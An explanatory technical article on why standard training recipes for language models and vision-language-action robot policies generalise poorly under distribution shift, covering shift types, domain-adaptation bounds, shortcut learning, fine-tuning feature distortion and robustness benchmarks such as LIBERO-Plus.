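# Why standard pretraining and optimisation recipes adapt poorly to distribution shift in robots and language models

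## What the standard recipe assumes, and how the world departs from it

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It arises because developers usually train a model once, on a fixed collection of examples, and then use it in places and at times that the collection does not cover. A language model, for example, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, and its training text stops at a date called the training cutoff. People continue to coin words after that date. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Its training demonstrations come from particular rooms with particular lamps, and those lamps are eventually replaced.

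### From raw data to a frozen model

Training starts with a dataset, such as web pages, books and code for a language model, or recordings of people steering a robot arm for a robot policy. Developers filter the data, choose the proportions of each kind and shuffle it. Gradient descent, the procedure that does the learning, works through the data in small batches and runs more smoothly when each batch resembles the whole dataset. Shuffling also discards the order in which the data was created, so a web page from 2014 may sit beside one from 2024. The dataset is normally complete before training begins. For *Puro-2B* (2026), a small language model trained on a tight budget, the developers wrote all the training data into static files in advance and then read the files in sequence.

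Pretraining comes next. A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, which start out random. A loss function scores each prediction: for a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights a small distance in the direction that lowers it:

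new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

The number η is the learning rate. (Large models use refinements of this rule, such as AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight using its recent gradients.) Developers repeat the step hundreds of thousands of times and rarely keep η fixed. In the run described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the learning rate rose to 4 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there for most of the run and then fell towards a tenth of that value, while the loss fell to about 1.7 over 7.1 trillion tokens. Large steps make fast progress early and small ones let the weights settle later, which works well when the target doesn't change. Some teams now delay the decrease. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models on six open language models, describes five that finished pretraining at the full learning rate. The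 team averaged the last few saved copies of the weights, and lowered the rate in a later stage on more carefully chosen text.

Fine-tuning continues gradient descent from the pretrained weights, using a smaller body of data closer to the intended job. A language model usually trains on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then with reinforcement learning, which favours outputs that score well on some check. Robot policies go through a comparable sequence. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) starts with a pretrained vision-language model and keeps it frozen while training a new movement-producing part for 113,400 steps. It then unfreezes everything for 75,000 steps and finishes with another 75,000 on in-house robot data. Much of this kind of robot training is behaviour cloning, in which the policy learns to copy the actions in recorded demonstrations.

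*Qwen-VLA* (2026), another robot model, has a fine-tuning stage that uses demonstrations "drawn from the target task distribution", and the last stage of *APT* (2026) has much the same purpose. The whole procedure therefore assumes that developers can sample the conditions of use today and that those conditions will not change.

Finally, the developers test the model on a held-out split, a random portion of the data that they kept out of training, then freeze the weights and release the model. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a cat detector in a smart cat door, which the maker never updates after installing it in a customer's home. Makers of language models do release new versions, but a full training run takes a lot of time and computing power. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report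 that training a model with 32 billion weights took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, including about 47 days before fine-tuning began.

### The average that training minimises

Write x for an input and y for the right answer. For a language model x is the text so far and y the next token; for a robot x is the camera image with the instruction and y the movement. Suppose the training examples are independent draws from one distribution, P_train(x, y). The quantity a developer would like to make small is the risk, the expected loss ℓ of the model f with weights θ:

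R_train(θ) = average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over all of P_train

Nobody can compute that, since nobody has the whole distribution. Training therefore uses the average over the n examples at hand,

R̂(θ) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f_θ(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f_θ(xₙ), yₙ)]

and looks for the weights that make this average low. The procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. Users, however, experience neither of these quantities. They experience R_use(θ), the expected loss over the data that turns up after release. The distance between what training measures and what users get splits into two parts:

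R_use(θ) − R̂(θ) = [R_use(θ) − R_train(θ)] + [R_train(θ) − R̂(θ)]

The right-hand bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows. The left-hand bracket is zero if the data encountered in use come from the training distribution. If they don't, its size can't be estimated from more examples from P_train. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) observed in *A theory of learning from different domains* that most machine-learning research assumes training and test data come from the same fixed distribution, and that the standard guarantee that training error is close to true error holds under that assumption.

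A random held-out split doesn't reveal the shift either. It gives an unbiased estimate of R_train because the model never saw those examples. A larger test set makes that estimate more precise but doesn't measure error under the shift. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, describe an early case from a handwriting-recognition competition run by NIST, the American standards agency. Census workers had written the training digits, and high-school students had written the official test digits. Systems with under 1% error on held-out Census digits did substantially worse on the students' digits. Yann LeCun later built the MNIST benchmark from the same material, putting both groups of writers in both the training and test sets. This made the two sets alike, as the theory requires, but it also meant the benchmark could no longer show the effect of the shift.

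Shuffling text across dates before splitting it gives the training and test sets the same mix of data, as LeCun's remix did for handwriting. This hides the drift that Thomas and colleagues measured in web text. Splitting by date is better, for example by training on everything up to June and testing on July, but it catches only shifts that have already happened. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) argue in *Temporal Generalization* that without strong assumptions about how the source of the data evolves, the future can differ from the past in any way.

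### Kinds of shift

One can write the joint distribution of inputs and answers in two ways, P(x) × P(y|x) or P(y) × P(x|y), where P(y|x) is the probability of answer y given input x. Different pieces can move. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found researchers using several names for one kind of shift and one name for several, and proposed definitions that come, slightly simplified, to this:

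- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) changes and P(x) stays the same.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. The mix of cases changes, while each kind of case looks as it always did.

Under covariate shift the correct rule stays the same, so a model that had the right answer for every possible input would still work. Trained networks fit the rule only where training examples were plentiful. Elsewhere they may rely on shortcuts, cues that happened to work in the training data. Under concept shift the rule itself changes, so even a model that captured the training data perfectly would be wrong.

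Label shift is milder but still reduces accuracy. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example with one measured feature. Its readings centre on −1.5 for one class and 1.5 for the other, each with variance 0.5. If the classes are equally common, the best dividing line is at 0. If the upper class rises to 80% of cases, the best line moves to about −0.23, and a model that still divides at 0 makes avoidable mistakes.

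Each kind of shift needs a different repair. For covariate shift, *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a correction that doesn't require correct answers for the new inputs. A classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones, and the model is then trained with more weight on the old examples that look most like the new. This works only if every new input had some chance of occurring in the old data; otherwise the required weight is infinite. For label shift, one can estimate the new mix of cases from the model's known pattern of confusions and its predictions on the new data. Concept shift generally requires new answers. In the chapter's extreme example, all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs "cats". The pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from them alone.

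A new lamp over a robot's table is approximately covariate shift, because the pixels change but the correct movement does not. It is only approximate because a pixel's value depends on the colour of both the object and the light. Suppose the robot is told to pick up the white cup. Under a red lamp, a white cup can produce the same pixels that a red cup produced in training, so P(y|x) has changed for those pixels. Usually the rest of the scene is reddish too, which shows that the colour comes from the lamp.

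A moved cup is also covariate shift, because the rule that held in training (reach for where the cup appears) still holds, even though the arm must now go somewhere else. Label shift describes the change almost as well. If the cup now stands mostly on the left, leftward reaches become more common, while the images that call for a leftward reach look as they did before. The two descriptions can both be true when the input fully determines the answer, as *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) stipulates that the two do not overlap, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, no one can tell covariate shift from label shift using the data alone.

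A new slang word causes both covariate shift and concept shift. It is covariate shift because the word now appears in the input but had probability zero in the training text, which leaves no old examples to reweight. It is also concept shift because a language model has to predict words, and the right answer for an old context has changed. For example, the new word is now a possible continuation of "that film was so".

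When a word gains a new meaning, the same string has a different right answer, which resembles concept shift. The new sense also tends to appear with different topics and neighbouring words, so P(x) and P(y|x) change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set that combination aside because they considered it rarer than the other shifts and so hard as to be impossible to solve. It doesn't seem rare in language, and the change in context can make the problem easier. How the shift is classified depends on how much text counts as the input. If x is the whole paragraph rather than the word alone, the surrounding text may settle which sense the writer meant, and the example is then a new input rather than an old input with a new answer.

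### A bound on error in a new domain

Ben-David and colleagues worked out how badly a model from one domain (the source, S) can do in another (the target, T). Their setting is binary classification, with a class H of possible models. Let d be the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the class is, and take m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every model h in H:

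ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ D̂ + 4√[(2d log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′] + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the model's error rate in the new domain, and ε_S(h) is its error rate in the old one, which training reduces. D̂ estimates the divergence between the old and new inputs, as measured by disagreements between models in H. Any two models in H disagree at some rate on old inputs and at some rate on new ones, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those rates for any pair. Estimating it requires no labels. The square-root term accounts for the finite sample, and is larger for more flexible classes and smaller for larger samples. λ is the lowest combined error, old domain plus new, that any single model in H achieves.

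The argument for the bound compares h with that best joint model, g. In the new domain, h can be wrong only where g is wrong or where h and g disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most their rate in the old domain plus half the true divergence. In the old domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The error of h in the new domain is therefore at most its error in the old domain, plus half the divergence, plus λ, the sum of g's errors in the two domains. The square root appears when D̂ replaces the true divergence.

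A new lamp changes the inputs, which raises D̂, the measured divergence between the two domains. A word that changes its meaning raises λ, the lowest combined error a single model can reach on both domains, because the same input then needs different answers and any single model must get one wrong. Computing λ requires correct answers from the new domain, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a term like this, which can't be estimated, as apparently inevitable in such bounds. A developer who collects only unlabelled inputs after release can therefore detect a rise in D̂ but can't estimate λ.

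The bound limits how large the error can be but does not predict failure. For large networks, the limit is also far too high to be numerically useful. With a VC dimension of one million and a million unlabelled inputs from each domain, the square-root term alone exceeds 20, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. A very flexible class also contains pairs of networks that agree on every old-lamp image and disagree on every new-lamp image. This puts the divergence at its maximum even if the network in use copes well with the new lamp. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) adds that the divergence can be hard to estimate and that the bound is restricted to two classes. That restriction matters here because next tokens and arm movements are not yes-or-no labels. The bound is still useful as a list of what contributes to error in the new domain. The standard recipe optimises only one item on that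 list, error in the old domain.

### Three failures

People who complain that a model "cannot adapt" can mean three things. The first is that a fixed model gives wrong outputs on new data, and the bound above concerns only this problem. Researchers test for it by holding the weights constant, changing the lighting or the date of the text, and comparing scores. The remedy is mostly to change training before release, with broader data or an objective that discourages shortcuts.

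Another failure is that a deployed model does not learn, however accurate it is. Once the developers freeze the weights, gradient descent no longer runs, so a robot can miss a thousand grasps under the new lamp without its network changing. A user can explain a new word in a prompt, and a language model may handle it correctly for the rest of the conversation, but its weights stay the same. One can test for this failure by checking whether anything in the system retains experience and whether performance improves with repeated exposure. Better pretraining data will not fix it, because the system needs a means of updating and a signal to update from, and in ordinary use nobody supplies the right answers.

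The last problem appears only when someone restarts training, and the model either learns the new data slowly or forgets what it knew. Detecting slow learning requires comparing the model with a fresh network trained on the same new data, and detecting forgetting requires retesting the model on the old data. The remedies change the training process itself, and developers already take such precautions between the stages of a single run. *From Pixels to Actions* mixed image-and-text examples into every other step of the second stage of robot training so that the model would keep its earlier abilities. *K2-Horizon* raised the learning rate again over 1,000 steps when it changed the data mix for its largest model.

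Madaan and colleagues compared a model trained once, on news from January 2012, with a copy that they updated every month. On later months, the stale model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 30% higher than the updated copy's. This is good evidence that a fixed model errs on new data. The monthly updates evidently helped, so the result doesn't support the claim that further training fails, and testing on later months doesn't measure whether the updated copy forgot what it had learned earlier. Madaan and colleagues also tried averaging, shrinking or extrapolating the weights from past months instead of training on new data, but no method consistently beat using the latest weights.

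## How training settles on cues that later fail

When a fixed model errs on new data, the error often comes from a cue it learned to rely on in training. Most datasets contain several cues that predict the right answer. Minimising average training error favours the cues that were most often right in that dataset, whether or not they will work next year or in another room.

### A cue that wins on the training data

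In a hypothetical task, a robot has to put cups in the left bin and bowls in the right bin. The people recording the demonstrations usually set cups down on the left of the table and bowls on the right, so position alone predicts the correct bin in 98% of demonstrations. Shape alone predicts it in only 95%, because the camera sometimes sees a cup from an angle that hides the handle. Once the robot is deployed, people put the objects down anywhere, and position predicts the correct bin only half the time.

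| Rule | Error on the demonstrations | Error after the objects move |
|---|---|---|
| Follow position | 2% | 50% |
| Follow shape | 5% | 5% |

Empirical risk minimisation picks position, because 2% is less than 5%. A random held-out split would show about 2% as well.

A network that uses both cues does no better. If the cues fail independently, they disagree in 6.8% of demonstrations, and position is right in about 72% of those. The rule with the lowest training error therefore still follows position whenever the two conflict, even though shape is right in 95% of conflicts once the objects move.

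In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a structural failure as one where a model that follows the intended rule can't reach the lowest possible error on the training distribution. Their medical example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information missing from the photograph, so the best model for that data would use the ink. But in a clinic, the model has to classify a lesion before anyone has marked it.

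### When several rules fit equally well

Often the intended rule and the shortcut have the same training error. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test photos averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points across the copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the photos, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the ordinary photos barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

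The same thing happened with language. The researchers pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times on the task of identifying whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, yet the resulting models differed substantially in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions.

Underspecification accounts for less of the damage than the term might suggest. Average accuracy on the pixelated photos was about 20%, so the typical network lost 56 points, while the spread between networks was only 2.4 points. Different seeds explain why nobody could predict which copy would do worst, but the poor performance of the group as a whole depends on which of the available rules training tends to find.

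In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have distinguished them by shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to use location.

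The network in that experiment connected every pixel to every unit. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken this shortcut. Robot designers can't simply rule out location this way, because the arm has to go to where the cup is.

### Why gradient descent favours easy cues

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how simple a cue is by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. They then built images that joined a handwritten digit, the easy half, to a small photograph, the hard half. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy. When the researchers swapped the photographs at random, the networks' outputs hardly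 changed, but when they swapped the digits, the outputs became unrelated to the class. One of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn.

In another test, the easy cue was right 95% of the time, while every complicated cue was right 100% of the time. Small networks reached 100% accuracy on test data when the researchers removed the easy cue. When it was present, the networks relied on it alone and stayed at about 95%, even after a search over learning rates and other settings. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised most of the examples where the easy cue was wrong. This is a worse failure than the one with the cups and bowls, where the shortcut had the lower training error.

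Training settles on simple cues partly because an example changes the weights less as the network gets better at classifying it. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, an example's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A cue that a linear classifier can detect lowers the loss from the first few steps. Once p reaches 0.99 on the examples where that cue works, the factor 1 − p is 0.01, so those examples contribute little to learning a more complicated cue.

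In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a cue predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. They find that networks rely too much on cues that are easier to extract but less reliable. The theory in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures ease of extraction by how closely a cue matches the patterns a network learns fastest.

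Shah and colleagues used artificial data in their experiments and present the wider claim as a conjecture. It also depends on the assumption that shortcuts in real data tend to be simple. This seems plausible for a robot, which can recognise a camera angle or a tablecloth from almost any part of the image but has to combine several words with a particular object to follow an instruction.

### Shortcuts in robot datasets

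Robot data contains many such cues because of how laboratories collect it. Open X-Embodiment combines over a million recorded episodes from datasets that different groups made with their own robots, rooms and cameras. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) compared 27 of these datasets with collections used to train vision models. They found that the robot datasets were much less varied internally and overlapped far less with each other. This may explain why three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment all went to pick up a Coke can when told to put a spoon on a towel in simulation. The spoon task and the can came from different component datasets.

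Some arithmetic explains why low variety and separation are a problem. Let u be what should determine the action (the instruction and the object's position) and v what should not (the viewpoint or background). Suppose there are two equally large datasets, u and v are independent within each, and the two share no values of u or v. Then

normalised mutual information between u and v = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the entropies of u and v inside the two datasets, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the viewpoint gives the task away completely. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the result falls to one third.

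The formula supports increasing variety less strongly than it appears to. The unnormalised mutual information stays at exactly one bit however large C becomes, because any viewpoint still identifies its dataset. The fraction shrinks only because the total entropy of u and v grows. Making the datasets overlap is more effective. If both contain the same viewpoints in the same proportions, viewpoint no longer reveals the dataset, and the mutual information is zero.

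Xing and colleagues also tested the idea on LIBERO, a simulated set of tabletop tasks. They paired one range of camera angles with one set of object positions and another range with another set, trained policies on both pairs, and then tested them with the pairs swapped. When the ranges were narrow and well separated, the policies acted according to the camera angle and never completed the swapped tasks. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced reliance on the shortcut in all three policies tested and eventually produced some successes. More object positions also helped the two policies that receive instructions, but not the one that works from images alone. People judged how far each policy had followed the shortcut, and the results don't show which cues policies trained on the full collection use.

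The model, as well as the data, affects whether training settles on a shortcut. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, fine-tuned several vision-language-action models on the same two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own angle, and again tested them with the pairs crossed. π0 and π0.5, two policies from the company Physical Intelligence, attempted the task that matched the camera angle in 99% and 100% of crossed trials. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, while a variant built on an earlier version of its vision-language model did so in 45%. Although SmolVLA avoided the shortcut, it completed only 10% of the crossed tasks, compared with 62% with the familiar pairings.

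Gerigk and colleagues looked for where the shortcut enters by blocking the action-producing part of the network from reading one kind of input, one layer at a time. In early layers, image information moved the internal state towards the task the camera angle suggested. In later layers of SmolVLA, the instruction moved it back. This correction was weak or reversed in the models that took the shortcut.

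Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before Acting*, also found that image information matters most in early layers. They blanked out the image features for the arm and the target object in three models. This greatly increased the error in the predicted movement when done in an early layer, but made little difference in the deepest layers. They conclude that visual information fades as it moves through the network. However, one would also expect this result if the network had already passed the relevant details from the image features to the action features before the deepest layers.

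### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit expected from starting with a pretrained vision-language model, whose features come from far more varied images than any robot dataset contains. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues explain the mechanism in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). A network with three weights is enough to show it.

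In a simple example, the network computes one feature, a·x₁ + b·x₂, and multiplies it by an output weight v. The correct output is 2(x₁ + x₂). Pretraining has already produced a good feature, with a = b = 1, so fine-tuning only has to raise v from 0 to 2. But the fine-tuning data is narrow, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a target of 2 in every example.

1. The first output is 0, which is too low, so gradient descent raises v.
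2. As soon as v is above zero, raising a also reduces the error, and a starts to grow too.
3. The gradient for b contains x₂ as a factor. Since x₂ is always 0, b stays at 1.
4. Training stops when v × a = 2. With squared error and very small steps, this happens at a ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25.

The network now fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, but for a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, it returns 1.25 instead of 2. Fine-tuning changed how the feature responds to x₁ but not to x₂, and the output weight v adjusted to the changed feature. If the developer had trained v alone, it would have reached 2 and the network would have returned the correct value for the new input. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed training the output layer first and then the whole network. In the example, the first stage would remove all the error, so the second would leave the feature unchanged.

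*Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss of visual recognition in a robot model by comparing OpenVLA, an open-source robot policy, with Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built from. OpenVLA had to place a carrot on whichever board showed a named symbol, while Prismatic only had to say where that board was. Scores fell from 62% for Prismatic to 32% for OpenVLA on weather icons, from 48% to 29% on traffic signs and from 47% to 26% on arrows. Placing a carrot is harder than answering a question, which might account for some of the difference. But the score for colours stayed at 69%, which suggests that the arm movements were not the main obstacle. Colour is also something robot demonstrations do require a policy to recognise.

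Further fine-tuning on 1,400 simulated demonstrations weakened OpenVLA's visual features a little more. A simple classifier using those features was 79.9% accurate on ImageNet photos before this step and 77.5% accurate after it.

Freezing the image encoder, the obvious remedy, reduced success to between 1% and 5% on all 13 tests with unfamiliar objects, textures or positions, including tests where ordinary fine-tuning had reached 81%. Kachaev and colleagues think the frozen features no longer matched the rest of the network as it changed. Freezing doesn't always cause failure, since SmolVLA normally keeps its entire vision-language model frozen and still works.

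An extra loss term did help. It penalises the policy's middle-layer image features for moving away from those of a separate, frozen vision model. Success rose on 12 of the 13 tests, for example from 55% to 67% under a strong texture change and from 43% to 58% with new object positions. The knowledge of symbols mostly did not come back, and the score for weather icons was 27%, even lower than before.

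Other methods fall between freezing the whole pretrained model and freezing none of it. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) proposes a partially frozen image encoder. In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep the image encoder close to its pretrained weights and gradually loosen the constraint towards the layers that produce actions. They report gains of up to 30%, in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

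Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* that a new camera angle mainly displaces the image features and that the rest of the policy still works. They froze π0.5 and trained only a scale and an offset for each image feature, about 4,000 numbers, using one new demonstration per task. Success from unfamiliar angles rose from 48.5% to 87.1%. Such a small correction could hardly have taught the policy new skills, which is good evidence that it already had them. But the correction requires a demonstration from the new angle, so the frozen policy was not robust on its own. The new angle in this test was also only unfamiliar, whereas in the crossed LIBERO tests it was a misleading cue about which task to do, and realigning the features would not necessarily remove that cue.

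### Objectives designed for shift

Minimising average error can lead to shortcuts, so Sagawa and colleagues proposed worst-group training, which divides the examples into groups and minimises the largest group error. Suppose someone marks the 2% of demonstrations in which position points to the wrong bin as a group. The position rule is wrong on all of that group and the shape rule on only 5% of it, so the objective now favours shape.

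However, the developer can mark the group only if somebody has already identified the shortcut, as *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) also notes. The choice of groups also matters. If the developer also marked the demonstrations in which shape misleads, each rule would be wrong on every demonstration in one group, and the objective would no longer favour either rule.

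Invariant risk minimisation, introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, uses data from several environments, such as different rooms, and looks for features for which the same output layer is best in every environment. Suppose position gives the right answer in 99% of demonstrations in one room and 97% in another, while shape gives it in 95% in both. The best degree of confidence in position differs between the rooms, so the method rejects position and accepts shape. It can only reject a shortcut whose reliability varies in the training data, so it would also accept position if position were right 98% of the time in both rooms.

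For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary training with a range of methods designed to handle distribution shift. They used seven image datasets and tuned every method with equal care. Ordinary training matched the specialised methods. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, because a developer facing an unknown shift has no data from that shift to tune on.

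Later robot results are more favourable to new objectives, but that criticism still applies to some of them. Gerigk and colleagues trained a small classifier to guess the task from the policy's image features. They reversed the classifier's gradient before it reached those features, so each training step made the task harder to guess from them. In the crossed LIBERO test, π0's shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0% and its success rose from 0% to 48%, with almost no loss on the familiar pairings. On a real two-armed robot, a SmolVLA variant that had followed the background and the cup's colour in every crossed trial went from 0% to 100% success.

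Classifiers trained afterwards could still predict the task from the image features, so the method had not erased the cue. Gerigk and colleagues think the instruction became the steadier signal because the features kept shifting during training. Penalising attention to the image worked less well, and π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed trials.

The results for π0.5 were poorer. One of three training runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%, and average success on the familiar pairings dropped from 66% to 45%. The researchers also had to set the strength of the reversed gradient separately for each model, and they chose it partly based on success on crossed trials. The crossed scores therefore don't show how well the method would handle a shift nobody had anticipated. Every experiment used just two tasks.

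Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, train a policy to predict features of future images while separating out scene-specific details. They report that it reached 69.1% on LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark of altered scenes, 11.4 points above the best alternative they tried. Well-tuned ordinary training no longer matches every specialised objective, at least in these tests, though independent comparisons like Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's would be more convincing.

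### The case for broader data

The other approach is to keep the training objective and change the data until the shortcut stops working. Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm by fine-tuning π0 on demonstrations of two objects, each filmed from a different angle. When the angles were swapped, the policy succeeded in only 20% of trials. Adding demonstrations of a third object filmed from both angles raised success to 75% and eliminated the shortcut, even though the new data didn't show either original object from the other's angle. Generating artificial views of the existing demonstrations from the other angle raised success to 55% without requiring new demonstrations.

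More variety can also backfire. In simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle. The success rate of MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, fell to zero on the crossed tests because the angle now identified the task exactly. Geirhos and colleagues had warned that enlarging a dataset doesn't by itself remove shortcuts. In the cup-and-bowl example, a few hundred demonstrations with the objects swapped would do more to remove the shortcut than a million with the cups on the left.

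It is still unclear whether broader data helps robots more than a new training objective. Xing and colleagues didn't test alternative objectives, and Gerigk and colleagues kept the demonstrations fixed while they varied the training method. Broadening the data is practical because it requires no changes to the training code, and the third object removed the shortcut without any loss weight to tune. But someone has to know which factor to vary, much as worst-group training requires knowing the groups.

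Broad data early in training also does not reliably protect a policy from narrow data later. In a second simulator, Gerigk and colleagues trained policies on two tasks, each with its own background colour, then tested them with the backgrounds swapped. SmolVLA never followed the background when the part of it that produces actions had already trained on many robot tasks, but followed it every time when that part was reset to random weights. π0.5 also followed the background every time, despite extensive robot pretraining.

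## Robot policies under changed light, cameras and object positions

The crossed tests of camera angles and backgrounds deliberately made a shortcut misleading. Most changes around a working robot are more ordinary, such as a replaced lamp, a knocked camera or a bowl left in a different spot. Researchers measure how such changes affect a fixed policy by making controlled changes to the test scene, called perturbations. The largest tests of this kind run in simulation, where a program can reset the scene thousands of times.

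### Seven changes to a simulated scene

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, started from 40 tasks in LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark, and changed one of seven things at a time:

- Light: the lamp's colour and direction, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows.
- Background: the textures of the walls, floor and tabletop.
- Camera: the main camera's distance (up to twice the original), its position around the scene (within cones of 15° to 75°) or its orientation (by 2° to 10°).
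- Starting pose: the joint angles at which the arm begins.
- Layout: extra objects on the table, or a new position for the target object.
- Instruction: a language model's rewording of the original.
- Sensor noise: blur, fog or distortion in the images.

They generated 500 variants for each kind of change in each of LIBERO's four task groups, 14,000 in all, and ran ten policies on them. Three were versions of OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA that predicts several movements at once. The others were OpenVLA itself, π0, π0-fast (which compresses movements into tokens), Nora, WorldVLA, UniVLA and RIPT-VLA. In unchanged scenes, each policy completed between 76.5% and 97.6% of tasks.

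The table gives success rates for five of them, in per cent. The last row is the average loss over all ten, in percentage points.

| Policy | Unchanged | Light | Background | Camera | Starting pose | Layout | Instruction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 51.4 |
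| π0 | 94.2 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 79.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 | 75.8 |
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 19.3 |
| Average loss, all ten | – | 30 | 23 | 62 | 60 | 30 | 25 | 40 |

Changing the camera position or starting pose lowered scores by about 60 points on average, roughly twice as much as changing the light. That ranking partly reflects the sizes of the changes, since there is no common scale for comparing a red lamp with a camera moved 50°. Fei and colleagues describe the perturbations as modest, which seems fair for a 2° turn of the camera but not for doubling its distance.

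The average for light also combines two groups of policies. Five lost 6 to 15 points, and the other five lost 27 to 72. At least four of the five that lost more had no camera on the robot's wrist.

### Why a wrist camera protects against new light

OpenVLA-OFT normally receives images from two cameras, one overlooking the table and one mounted on the wrist. Fei and colleagues trained a version that receives only the table view. In unchanged scenes, this version scored 95.3%, close to the two-camera version's 97.1%. Under new lighting, it fell to 68.2%, while the two-camera version scored 85.8%. Tests under the original lighting alone would have shown little benefit from the second camera.

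Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames to find out how much the wrist image contributes. With both cameras black, success fell to almost zero, so the policies had not simply memorised movements. With only the overview camera black, three policies still completed 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of tasks. They conclude that the wrist camera shows the object's shape and its contact with the gripper at close range, and that new light affects this view less than the overview.

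The blackout test shows that the wrist image is often enough to finish a task, but it doesn't measure how much that image changes under new light. The comparison between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT is therefore better evidence that the wrist camera protects against lighting changes. The wrist camera can't explain all the differences between policies, though, because OpenVLA and the one-camera OpenVLA-OFT both rely on the overview camera, yet OpenVLA lost 72 points under new light and the one-camera OpenVLA-OFT lost 27.

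The benefit looks even larger when the overview camera moves, with 59.7% success against 16.8%. But the test left the wrist camera in place, so the two-camera policy kept one familiar view. In a real workshop, somebody might knock or replace either camera. A second view also doesn't guarantee robustness, because π0 receives several images too and reached only 15.8% success.

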